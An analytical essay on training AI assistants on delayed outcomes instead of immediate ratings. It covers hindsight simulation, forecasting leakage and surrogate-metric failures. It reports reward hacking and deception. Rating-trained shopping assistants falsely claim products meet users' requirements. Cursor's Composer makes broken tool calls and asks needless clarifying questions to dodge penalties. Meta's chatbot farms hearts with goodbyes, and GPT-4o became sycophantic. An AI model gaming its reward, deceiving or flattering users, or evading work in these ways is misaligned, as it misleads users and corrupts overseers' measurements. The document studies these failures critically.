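The professor with the worst effect on later courses ranked sixth best in student evaluations and seventh best in calculus results. Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason. Professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught to it. Students of more experienced professors did worse in calculus but better in later courses, perhaps because those professors taught the subject more broadly. A disappointing calculus grade may also have led students to work harder afterwards.

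The negative correlations are probably too strong, though. The model's own estimates imply a correlation of only about −0.15 between professors' effects on calculus and on later courses, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The −0.68 comes from estimates for individual professors, which can be negatively correlated even if the true effects are unrelated. If a class does well in both calculus and later courses, the model attributes much of this to the class. If a class does well in calculus but badly later, the model can't attribute the pattern to the class, so it estimates that the professor has a positive effect on calculus and a negative effect on later courses.

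The safer conclusion is that high evaluations didn't identify the professors who helped students later. In a 2008 version that covered more subjects, Carrell and West called evaluations "poor predictors" of later achievement. Even this conclusion is a problem for a university that promotes professors based on their evaluations.

### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give a formal account of how an adviser can influence its own rating. Let s be the state of the world, such as whether a washing machine fits through the buyer's doorway, and let z be her state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the utility she can expect, given both. Her state of mind matters because it determines what she does next. Slightly simplified, the two values are

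foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from her own beliefs b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from a simulator P(s | w)

Here w is the simulator's information, which need not include the conversation.

Suppose a machine that fits is worth 1 to the buyer, one that doesn't fit is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The cheapest machine has a 20 percent chance of fitting. If the assistant assures her that it will fit, she becomes 95 percent confident and buys it. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but with an accurate simulator the hindsight value is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. If the assistant tells her the truth, she doesn't buy the machine and both values are 0. Training on immediate ratings therefore favors the false assurance over the truth, and training on hindsight ratings reverses that preference.

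The conversation affects both values because it affects what she buys. But it can't affect whether the machine fits, and the hindsight value reflects that.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how long to wait. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the share of the largest possible difference in utility that she can miss is at most

γᴺ⁺¹

where γ is the discount factor. With a step of one day, a six-week wait leaves at most about 1 percent unseen if γ is 0.9, but up to 65 percent if γ is 0.99. A rating after six weeks is therefore nearly complete only if the machine's later life hardly matters to the buyer.

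### A simulated buyer who sees the result

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and collecting data by letting people suffer from bad advice is unethical. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates the consequences instead. A simulated user talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, and an evaluator gives feedback only after the simulator reveals the result. To produce training data, the evaluator compares conversations with two stores and picks the better service.

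Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants, and each conversation concerned three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see all the details, including that some features were "not specified". The user had one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution, but couldn't see the features. She could choose one option or none.

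The assistants were two small models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the user, the evaluator and the simulator, so the "RLHF" in these experiments also used simulated ratings. The user learns only about the option she chose under partial hindsight, and everything about all three options under oracle hindsight.

The researchers measured true utility as follows:

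- 0 if the user buys nothing
- −1 if she buys something that doesn't meet her requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any option that meets it, divided by the price she paid

In one example, two televisions had 8K resolution, one for $1,860 and one for $1,438. Buying the cheaper one gives a utility of 1, and buying the more expensive one gives 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. The assistant trained on immediate ratings recommended a third television for $1,010 and claimed it was 8K, although its resolution wasn't specified.

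During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. Llama-2-7B, trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a true utility of −0.71, which is worse for users than buying nothing. With partial hindsight, the rating was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. Restaurant and course advice showed the same pattern.

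The effects also carried over to other tasks to some extent. On a set of tests for made-up facts, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was originally 0.44. Training on immediate ratings of shopping advice changed it to 0.43, while training on hindsight ratings raised it to 0.50.

### What 200 people thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used the version trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) and ten used the version trained with partial hindsight (RLHS). Participants could ask about the price and the feature they needed, and received answers the models had written in advance. They made a choice and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers also decided whether to keep or return the product, which gave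 the regret rate.

| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared the two assistants by immediate ratings would have found no real difference, or a tiny advantage for the worse one. Among RLHF users, immediate ratings had no significant correlation with true utility (p = 0.47).

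The reported p-value for the difference in true utility, 4 × 10⁻⁸, treats all 200 participants as independent. But everyone who used the same assistant in the same scenario chose from the same prepared answers, so the study is closer to ten comparisons than to 200. The RLHS version did better consistently across scenarios, so chance is still an unlikely explanation. The study didn't include the original model, so we can't know how much of the gap comes from RLHS helping and how much from RLHF doing harm. Participants were also assigned a requirement and didn't spend their own money, so they were reacting to imaginary consequences.

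### When a wrong simulator helps

Hindsight can help even if the simulator is inaccurate. Suppose the simulator reports the wrong result 30 percent of the time, regardless of the machine or what the assistant said. Every average outcome then shrinks to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times its true value. The false assurance from the earlier example scores −0.24 instead of −0.60, which is still worse than the 0 for telling the truth. Training still favors telling the truth, but needs more data to detect the smaller difference.

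Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by letting Llama-2-7B simulate the outcomes of its own advice. True utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator and −0.71 with immediate ratings. The result is encouraging, but the simulator only had to determine whether a product had a certain feature, and its mistakes may have been close to random.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If the simulator assigns the cheapest machine a 70 percent chance of fitting, buying it scores 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, although its true value is −0.6. Training then rewards the assistant for persuading users to buy it. The assistant can thus learn to steer users toward whatever the simulator overrates. This can happen even though, as Liang and colleagues correctly argue, the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, because they don't depend on what it tells the user.

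The argument also assumes that the assistant's claims don't influence the simulator. A language model may simulate a successful delivery just because the assistant said "this machine will fit your doorway". Even if the simulated result is right, the evaluator has also read the conversation and may give a charming assistant a better hindsight rating for the same result.

*OdysSim* (2026) describes a model that exploited automatic judges in a related task. Researchers trained it to imitate human behavior and used other models to count its mistakes. It learned to give short, generic answers, which contained fewer claims to check. Success inside a simulator also proves little by itself. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) reports that its recommender earned the highest total reward from a simulated user, but the same simulator had also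 supplied its training reward. The paper calls the simulator a useful proxy and "not an oracle".

### What the buyer never finds out

In the human study, people who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If the assistant wrongly tells a shopper that no machine will fit through her doorway, she may still be grateful for the advice when she rates it again. Shoppers who buy may be disappointed and give a low rating, but those who don't buy usually never learn what they missed. Training on hindsight ratings could therefore make an assistant too discouraging.

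Partial hindsight can also miss harm to people who do buy. In one of the paper's examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and models at $950 and $770 both had them. The assistant trained with partial hindsight called the $950 model "the only option that meets your requirement", and the customer bought it. With partial hindsight, she learns that the racks are adjustable but not that she overpaid by $180, so she has no reason to complain. Oracle hindsight would show her the cheaper model, but real shoppers rarely get such complete information.

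The consequences in RLHS are also only one step away. A buyer finds out at once whether her television is 8K, and nothing happens later to change her mind. RLHS is therefore a good test of whether hindsight discourages lying about checkable facts, but a poor one for outcomes that take months. In the course setting, for example, a user may learn that a course offers a certificate but not whether the certificate helps her get a job. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences with several stages may need more elaborate simulations.

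Finally, the simulated evaluator has to judge as people would. Liang and colleagues checked theirs on ten scenarios with 30 participants each. It chose the same store as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. However, ten out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70 percent, and the judgment is unusually easy when the requirement is explicit. In a different experiment with simulated buyers, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports only 61.6 percent accuracy. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four models could predict if users liked personalized research reports, and none did better than always guessing the more common answer.

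No direct replication of the RLHS human study seems to have appeared by late 2026. Researchers have applied related ideas to harder problems, but with weaker tests. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) describes simulating the long-run consequences of advice so that a model can improve its answer. Given a disguised version of the decision that led to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the model's advice included warnings of legal and reputational risks only after the simulation. This is only one case, and it is famous enough that the model may have recognized it even with the names removed. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), a model practiced medicine on simulated patients, but each patient had only one visit and an automatic rater judged the treatment, so nobody could observe whether a patient recovered.

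### Learning from questions that already have answers

A company can also avoid waiting by using outcomes it already knows. It could take last year's purchases, hide everything that happened afterwards, and train a model to predict which buyers kept their machines, checking each prediction immediately. Researchers have developed this method mainly for forecasting world events, because prediction markets, where people bet on such events, provide thousands of questions with known answers.

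If a model gives an event probability p, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the usual reward is

1 − (p − y)²

The squared error between the forecast probability p and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) is called the Brier score, and lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. When q is 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while a falsely certain forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.30. A persuasive explanation doesn't improve the score, because the score depends only on the forecast and the outcome.

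Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 automatically generated ones. For each question, they gave the model news headlines from before a randomly chosen date. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the original model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market itself. Averaging helped, since a single forecast from a version trained on only the Polymarket questions scored 0.199, about the same as o1.

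The choice of algorithm also affected how extreme the forecasts were. In standard GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks the large penalties for confident mistakes. The model trained this way put 39 percent of its forecasts below 10 percent or above 90 percent, compared with 8 percent for the model trained without the division.

*Future-as-Label* (2026) also reports gains in accuracy and calibration (how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies). *ReLiveGym* (2026) extends the idea from single questions to whole weeks. Agents act in a replay of past events, and after each simulated day they receive a record of their commitments, what happened and how many false alarms they raised.

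### How the answer leaks into the past

A model can score well on an old question by finding the answer instead of forecasting it, and hiding the answer is hard. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues generated questions from about 248,000 news articles and kept about 52,000 questions. Over 40 percent of the questions selected partway through the process contained the answer, despite instructions not to include it. Training on such questions made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for hints that real questions don't contain.

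Search engines are another source of leaks. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports searches for evidence on 393 settled questions, with date filters set to return only pages from before each question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41 percent of questions on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo. For a question about North Korean missile tests, a 2016 article had a sidebar that mentioned a 2023 launch.

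On 93 questions for which a page fully revealed the answer, a model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with strongly leaking ones. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, so nearly all the model's apparent skill came from leaks. The average inflation in published tests may be smaller, because this comparison used only questions with a fully revealing page and gave the model the leaking pages alone.

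A search can leak an outcome even when the pages it returns are correctly dated and contain no later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, that returned an article about the Electoral College. The article is relevant only because of what happened at the US Capitol in 2021. The choice of questions can also give the answer away. If a question about whether something will happen by December has already been settled in June, the event probably happened. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested their model only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

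The model may also remember the answer from its original training. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling it to ignore later knowledge doesn't work, because it can't reliably tell when it learned something. Repeating questions in training causes a similar problem. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once, because it "learns the future" on a second pass.

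*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes estimating how much memory inflates a score by comparing questions settled before and after the end of the model's training data, adjusting for difficulty. Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly snapshots of the news, limited to articles from at least a month before each answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers still need to test whether results from such archives match live performance.

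Strict filtering can also leave a model with outdated evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches for its own evidence, with three layers of filters against leaks. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions (lower is better), which they present as a win over Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. But both did slightly worse than always answering 50 percent, and the market scored about 0.19. In one example, the model had to forecast in June 2026 whether President Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran that month. The filter rejected both pages the model tried to open, and the model relied on an article from August 2024. It guessed 20 percent and got a good score because no meeting took place.

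Training on questions as they are settled, as in *FutureWorld* (2026), prevents most of these leaks but brings back the wait.

Even without leaks, advising a buyer differs from forecasting a missile test, because the advice affects her satisfaction while the forecast doesn't affect the test. Old records show only the result of the advice she received, not what would have happened with different advice. A model trained on these records can learn which machines fit which homes, which could make it a better simulator for RLHS. But the records are confounded, so the simulator may overrate a brand that careful buyers tend to choose. Separately, rewarding a system for real outcomes gives it an incentive to influence them.

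### When to ask and what to reveal

A buyer learns on delivery day whether her machine fits, within a few weeks whether it is too loud, and after some years whether it lasts. The company should ask for her feedback once she knows the consequence it cares about most, but before she has forgotten what the assistant told her. It can remind her by showing her the original conversation.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected delayed feedback from eight people who used chatbots in their everyday lives for two weeks. A browser extension asked for a rating after certain conversations. If an email on a similar topic arrived later, the extension showed the conversation again and asked for a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. The trust rating changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them.

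This is only weak evidence that consequences changed people's minds. The p-value for trust was 0.045, none of the other four measures was significant, and 69 percent of the conversations were about homework. An email also doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice. Some changes clearly followed from new information. One participant told colleagues about a workplace policy and learned that it no longer existed. But another became more skeptical of the chatbot's praise because the surveys kept asking about it. A company can separate these effects by asking a random group of users again before they know the consequences.

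An event such as a delivery is a convenient trigger for requesting feedback, but it leaves out everyone who bought nothing. The company should contact these people on a schedule and tell them what they missed. For instance, it could measure the doorways of a few people who left without buying and list the machines that would have fit. It could also show buyers the cheapest machine that met their needs. The assistant must not choose what to reveal, or it will learn to reveal whatever makes its advice look good.

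The buyer is the best judge of whether she likes her machine, but she may defend an expensive choice and usually knows little about the alternatives. An independent expert can judge whether the advice was sound given what the assistant knew, and so avoid blaming it for a dent. The assistant's charm is less likely to affect answers to factual questions such as "Does it fit?" than answers to "Was the assistant helpful?". If the company uses simulated evaluators to save money, it should regularly compare their judgments with those of real buyers, including buyers of new kinds of products.

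### People who never answer

Gebreegziabher and colleagues got both ratings for only 71 of 182 conversations. Missing answers can reverse a comparison if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people use each version of an assistant, and 20 percent of satisfied buyers answer the six-week survey. Among dissatisfied buyers, 60 percent of those who used the old version answer, but only 30 percent of those who used the new one do, because it is so friendly that they blame themselves. The survey would then be biased in favor of the new version.

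| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Actually satisfied | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| Satisfied among those who answer | 160 of 280 (57%) | 140 of 230 (61%) |
| Satisfied if silence counts as satisfaction | 880 of 1,000 (88%) | 910 of 1,000 (91%) |

The new version is worse, but it scores better whether the company leaves out silent buyers or counts them as satisfied. Training on either score would reward the assistant for discouraging complaints. The company can give more weight to answers from the kinds of buyers who seldom respond, but this works only if its records include the reasons people stay silent, and they won't show which buyers are silent because they blame themselves.

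If the company assumes nothing about silent buyers, true satisfaction could be anywhere from 16 to 88 percent for the old version and from 14 to 91 percent for the new one. The company can narrow these ranges by choosing some silent buyers at random and making a real effort to get their answers, for example by phoning or paying them. Here it would find that about 89 percent of the old version's silent buyers are satisfied, but only 73 percent of the new version's. With 100 such calls per version, the estimated 10-point drop in overall satisfaction would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the company would need a few hundred calls for a clear answer.

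## Detecting when optimization has broken the surrogate

Suppose the washing-machine company has learned from its phone calls how ratings relate to outcomes under the old version of its assistant. Six weeks after the conversation, 80 percent of satisfied buyers are doing well, compared with 30 percent of unsatisfied ones. Half of all buyers are satisfied, so 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 percent do well. The relationship also held in past A/B tests, so the company starts training the assistant to raise satisfaction.

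The assistant learns to overstate how well a machine will suit the buyer, and satisfaction rises to 90 percent. A surrogate index based on the old figures predicts that 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75 percent of buyers will do well. But only 20 percent of the newly satisfied buyers do well. In the table, these buyers are assumed to have been typical of unsatisfied buyers before the change.

| | Buyers | Do well with old version | Do well with new version |
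|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with either version | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Satisfied only with the new version | 40 | 12 | 8 |
| Satisfied with neither | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 55 | 51 |

The company expects a gain of 20 points and gets a loss of 4, which is an example of the surrogate paradox. Its A/B test correctly measured a 40-point rise in satisfaction. Surrogacy fails because the version still helps predict the outcome even when the rating is known. A satisfied buyer has an 80 percent chance of doing well with the old version and a 53 percent chance (48 of 90) with the new one. Comparability also fails, because 63 percent of satisfied buyers do well in an experiment with equal groups (88 of 140), compared with 80 percent in the old data.

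Past A/B tests did not reveal this problem because they covered changes, such as faster replies or clearer comparison tables, that people had made for other reasons. Few of those changes raised the rating by misleading people, because nobody had been looking for ways to do that. Training searches through a huge number of behaviors and reinforces whatever raises the rating, including behaviors that raise it by misleading people.

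### A predictor that passed its test

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) documents this sequence in a real product, Meta's AI chatbot. Users can put a heart on a reply, and about 0.1 percent of replies get one. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, even after Meta's researchers adjusted for chatbot use. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and tested it on ten earlier chatbot models, none of which Meta had optimized for hearts. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in live A/B tests.

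They then trained the chatbot on the predictor. With the largest weight on hearts, the rate of heart reactions rose by 28 percent, but the chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 16 percent and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and a user who typed gibberish got repeated goodbyes. People often put a heart on a farewell, so replies with "bye" had been twice as likely as the average reply to get one.

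The predictor was right that hearts would increase. The weak assumption was that more hearts meant more satisfied users. Han and colleagues report no retention figures for the trained models, so we don't know whether more users stayed.

The goodbyes are the most obvious problem but probably a small part of the effect. Per 100,000 replies, the new model got 28 more hearts, and about 2,080 more replies contained "bye". If a goodbye still doubled the chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would account for only about two of the 28. Most of the others probably came from a more cheerful tone, which is much harder to classify as good or bad. Filtering out every "bye" would leave nearly all of the change.

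A reward score can also rise when even the short-term live metric does not. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's chatbot for social conversation. A reward model trained on user conversations rated version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons. For successful versions, that figure had usually been between 50 and 65 percent. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, rated version 12's replies higher in only 43.7 percent of comparisons. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent.

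Meta's team now tries to keep the first score below 65 percent and treats a large gap between the two scores as a warning. The next three versions followed this rule and did well. But the threshold is based on one clear failure, and the right number for another company would depend on its reward model and on how much each version changes. The live test lasted a week and measured engagement, so it could show that the reward no longer predicted engagement but not whether engagement was good for users.

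A separate evaluation model can also miss the failure. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on Ash, a mental-health chatbot. The researchers used one model to choose replies for training and another to predict from simulated conversations whether users would return. When simulated and live comparisons both showed a significant change, the second model predicted its direction correctly 86 percent of the time. Yet it gave a high score to a chatbot that one training method had caused to keep repeating a filler token. The researchers found the fault by reading the conversations.

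A reward can work for choosing among a model's ordinary replies and still fail as a target for reinforcement learning. In one experiment, training on a reward that had worked for choosing replies increased their average length from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. Choosing among existing replies limits how far behavior can move, while reinforcement learning can make the model often produce replies that it would almost never have produced before training.

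### Composer's two loopholes

Cursor tried to avoid some of these problems by training its coding agent, Composer, on real users' reactions. (The product was renamed Grok Build in November 2026, according to Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Cursor in March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the training loop. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

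In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards.

One case involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, so an attempt with probability p of success earns 2p − 1 on average. For a hard task with p = 0.2, that is −0.6. A deliberately broken call earns 0, which is better, because the example never enters training. Training made failed attempts less likely, which left more probability for broken calls even though nothing rewarded them directly. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this example they now earn −1, so a real attempt is never worse.

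In the other loophole, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because part of its reward came from its edits and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. However many questions it asked, editing never became the better-rewarded choice again, and the editing rate fell steeply. Cursor couldn't penalize all questions, because a good agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. It noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate, but did not publish the new formula.

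This second loophole could also have improved Cursor's headline metric. Suppose 60 of 100 requests are easy and 40 are risky, and users keep 90 percent of easy edits and 40 percent of risky ones. An agent that attempts every request makes 54 + 16 = 70 lasting edits, so 70 percent of its edits persist. If it answers the risky requests with questions, 90 percent of its edits persist, but users get only 54 lasting edits. Cursor doesn't say whether this contributed to the 2.28 percent gain. Dividing the number of lasting edits by the number of requests, instead of by the number of edits, would rule it out.

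People can exploit a metric in the same way, as in the industry workshop's example of notifications sent every seven days to raise engagement on day 7. Suppose each extra point of engagement on day 7 came with 0.6 extra points on day 60 in past experiments. If the notification adds 5 points on day 7, the index predicts a gain of 3 points on day 60. The actual gain may be smaller, because day 60 comes four days after the eighth notification and some annoyed users may have deleted the app by then. The team could detect this early by checking whether engagement also rises on days 6 and 8, as it should with a better product, or only spikes on day 7.

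Sigerson and colleagues add that an index can become outdated even within one type of experiment, such as notification experiments, because later experiments may work differently from earlier ones. This can happen even if nobody is gaming the metric.

### GPT-4o and the users who came back

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once. According to its postmortem of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, the primary reward had limited sycophancy until the addition of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data weakened its influence. A small change in the rewards' relative weights can make training favor sycophancy. Suppose a flattering reply loses 1 point on the primary reward and gains 1.5 on user ratings. If ratings have half the weight of the primary reward, the reply's net score is −0.25. If they have 0.8 times the weight, its net score is +0.2.

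Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy.

The postmortem gives no details of the A/B results that outweighed the expert testers' doubts. Four OpenAI employees told the *New York Times* that users preferred the responses of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*). Two surrogates, ratings and return visits, therefore favored the version that OpenAI soon withdrew. The employees were anonymous and the article gives no numbers, but their account fits OpenAI's statement that its A/B tests track usage as well as ratings.

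The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem. If they are right, OpenAI had the information it needed but gave more weight to the metrics.

OpenAI also had trouble finding a safe version to return to. It restored the March version, GG, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. An A/B test of HH against GG would show only how much worse HH was, and would miss any harm common to both.

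### How preference training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, February 2026) explains when training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic. It analyzes training that raises reward while keeping the model close to its original behavior. In the ideal case, such training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

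Suppose a user states something false, and the original model agrees in a share p of its replies and corrects the user in the rest. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among agreeing replies and m₀ the average among correcting ones. Training changes the share that agree by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀]

Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. For example, if the model originally agrees 20 percent of the time, every agreeing reply gets a reward of 1 and every correction gets 0, the share of agreeing replies rises to 40 percent with β = 1 and 65 percent with β = 2. If the model never agreed originally, p is zero and the share stays at zero.

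Average rewards can mislead because e^(βr) gives extra weight to very high rewards. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while 90 percent of agreeing replies have a reward of 0 and 10 percent have a reward of 5. Corrections have the higher average reward (1 against 0.5), and light training with β = 0.1 reduces agreement from 20 to 19.4 percent. With β = 1, agreement rises to 59 percent because the agreeing replies with a reward of 5 become much more common. A company that tested only a lightly trained version would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

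Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in rewards to the people who compare replies. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average of

ln[P / (1 − P)]

where P is the chance that annotators prefer the agreeing reply in a pair. Counting which type of reply wins more pairs isn't enough. If annotators prefer the agreeing reply 60 percent of the time in nine pairs and 1 percent of the time in a tenth, the average is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favors correction although agreement wins nine pairs out of ten.

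To measure the gap in practice, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On about 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the endorsing replies had the higher average reward. They then generated several ordinary replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they generated more replies per question, sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward favored agreement and decreased on the others.

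This second result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because choosing replies with a reward that favors agreement will almost inevitably produce more agreement. The reasoning isn't quite circular, since the researchers had measured the gap on replies from a different model. They also found that a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than its predecessor, even though the reward favored correction on most questions.

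Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) doubt that human preferences are the main cause. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they graded replies in three large preference datasets. The preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. This margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values.

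They also found that training a small model against automated judges whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points compared with instructions that played those values down. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

The two papers are compatible, because a weak average preference for flattery can still produce a lot of sycophancy if training is strong and the highest rewards go to flattering replies. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results make it hard to argue that people simply prefer flattery, and suggest that companies should check each kind of question separately.

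Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in such agreement is ln(m₁/m₀)/β, or zero if m₁ is below m₀. In the simple example with rewards of 1 and 0, the penalty is 1, and agreement stays at 20 percent. They haven't tested the penalty in training. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses.

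### Whether a longer horizon helps

Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode, would help the washing-machine company. Buyers who believed the overstated advice find out within six weeks that their machines don't suit them, so asking them about regret would reveal the problem, as hindsight ratings did in the RLHS study.

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want companies to apply this idea to personal advice. They propose that every provider offer an optional mode trained and evaluated on delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress toward the user's goals. They also warn that retention targets reward continued use even when less use would be better for the user.

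Waiting longer doesn't fix a poorly chosen outcome. Suppose 100 anxious people use each of two chatbots. The first helps 60 of them recover, and 25 still use it every day a year later. The second mostly reassures people, helps 30 recover, and has 50 daily users after a year. Retention may favor the second chatbot after a week, a month and a year, because it counts people who still need help as successes. Retention is an even stranger target for an assistant that helps people buy washing machines, since a buyer with a good machine may not need the assistant for ten years, while a buyer with a bad one may be back next week.

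Evidence on whether heavy chatbot use is harmful is mixed. Zhu and colleagues cite research on Ash, a mental-health app, in which people who used it more improved more on a standard depression questionnaire. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied ChatGPT and found that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes. Both findings are correlations. People may keep using a mental-health app because it is helping them, and loneliness may lead people to spend more time with a chatbot. A company that targets retention needs randomized evidence that the changes it makes to raise retention also improve users' well-being.

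Training on distant outcomes is also technically difficult, which pushes developers back toward faster signals. In simulated conversations, Zhu and colleagues found that predicted return visits hardly differed between candidate replies. Choosing replies by those predictions alone raised predicted retention by 0.78 percentage points, less than half the gain from a mix of 26 behavioral signals. Rewarding only the user's agreement achieved over 90 percent of the mix's gain. Rewards of this kind also made users write shorter messages with fewer signs of distress. The researchers attribute this to people disclosing less rather than feeling better, so a company that monitored distress in messages would have mistaken a harm for an improvement.

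A company can still treat an unexpected fall in retention as a warning that needs an explanation, but a rise is weak evidence that users are better off.

### Whether users punish bad service

Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users "trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each attempted cheat works like a bug report. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) similarly argues that, for a video recommender, direct user feedback is less open to reward hacking than a learned reward model. In its live tests, training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.61 percent, compared with 0.54 percent for the reward model. The difference is small, and we can't tell from watch time whether the system was exploiting its users' habits.

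The argument is strong when users can quickly notice a problem. No real user would tolerate a chatbot that repeats a filler token, and programmers often find out within minutes that code doesn't run. ChatGPT's users complained about HH almost immediately, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within three days.

User reactions can correct a model only if users notice the problem and their reactions affect the reward. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, so an edit that leaves a security hole may count as a success long before anyone finds the hole. When Composer made broken tool calls, Cursor's own data filter kept the failures out of training, regardless of how users reacted. By monitoring the editing rate, Cursor discovered that Composer was asking too many clarifying questions.

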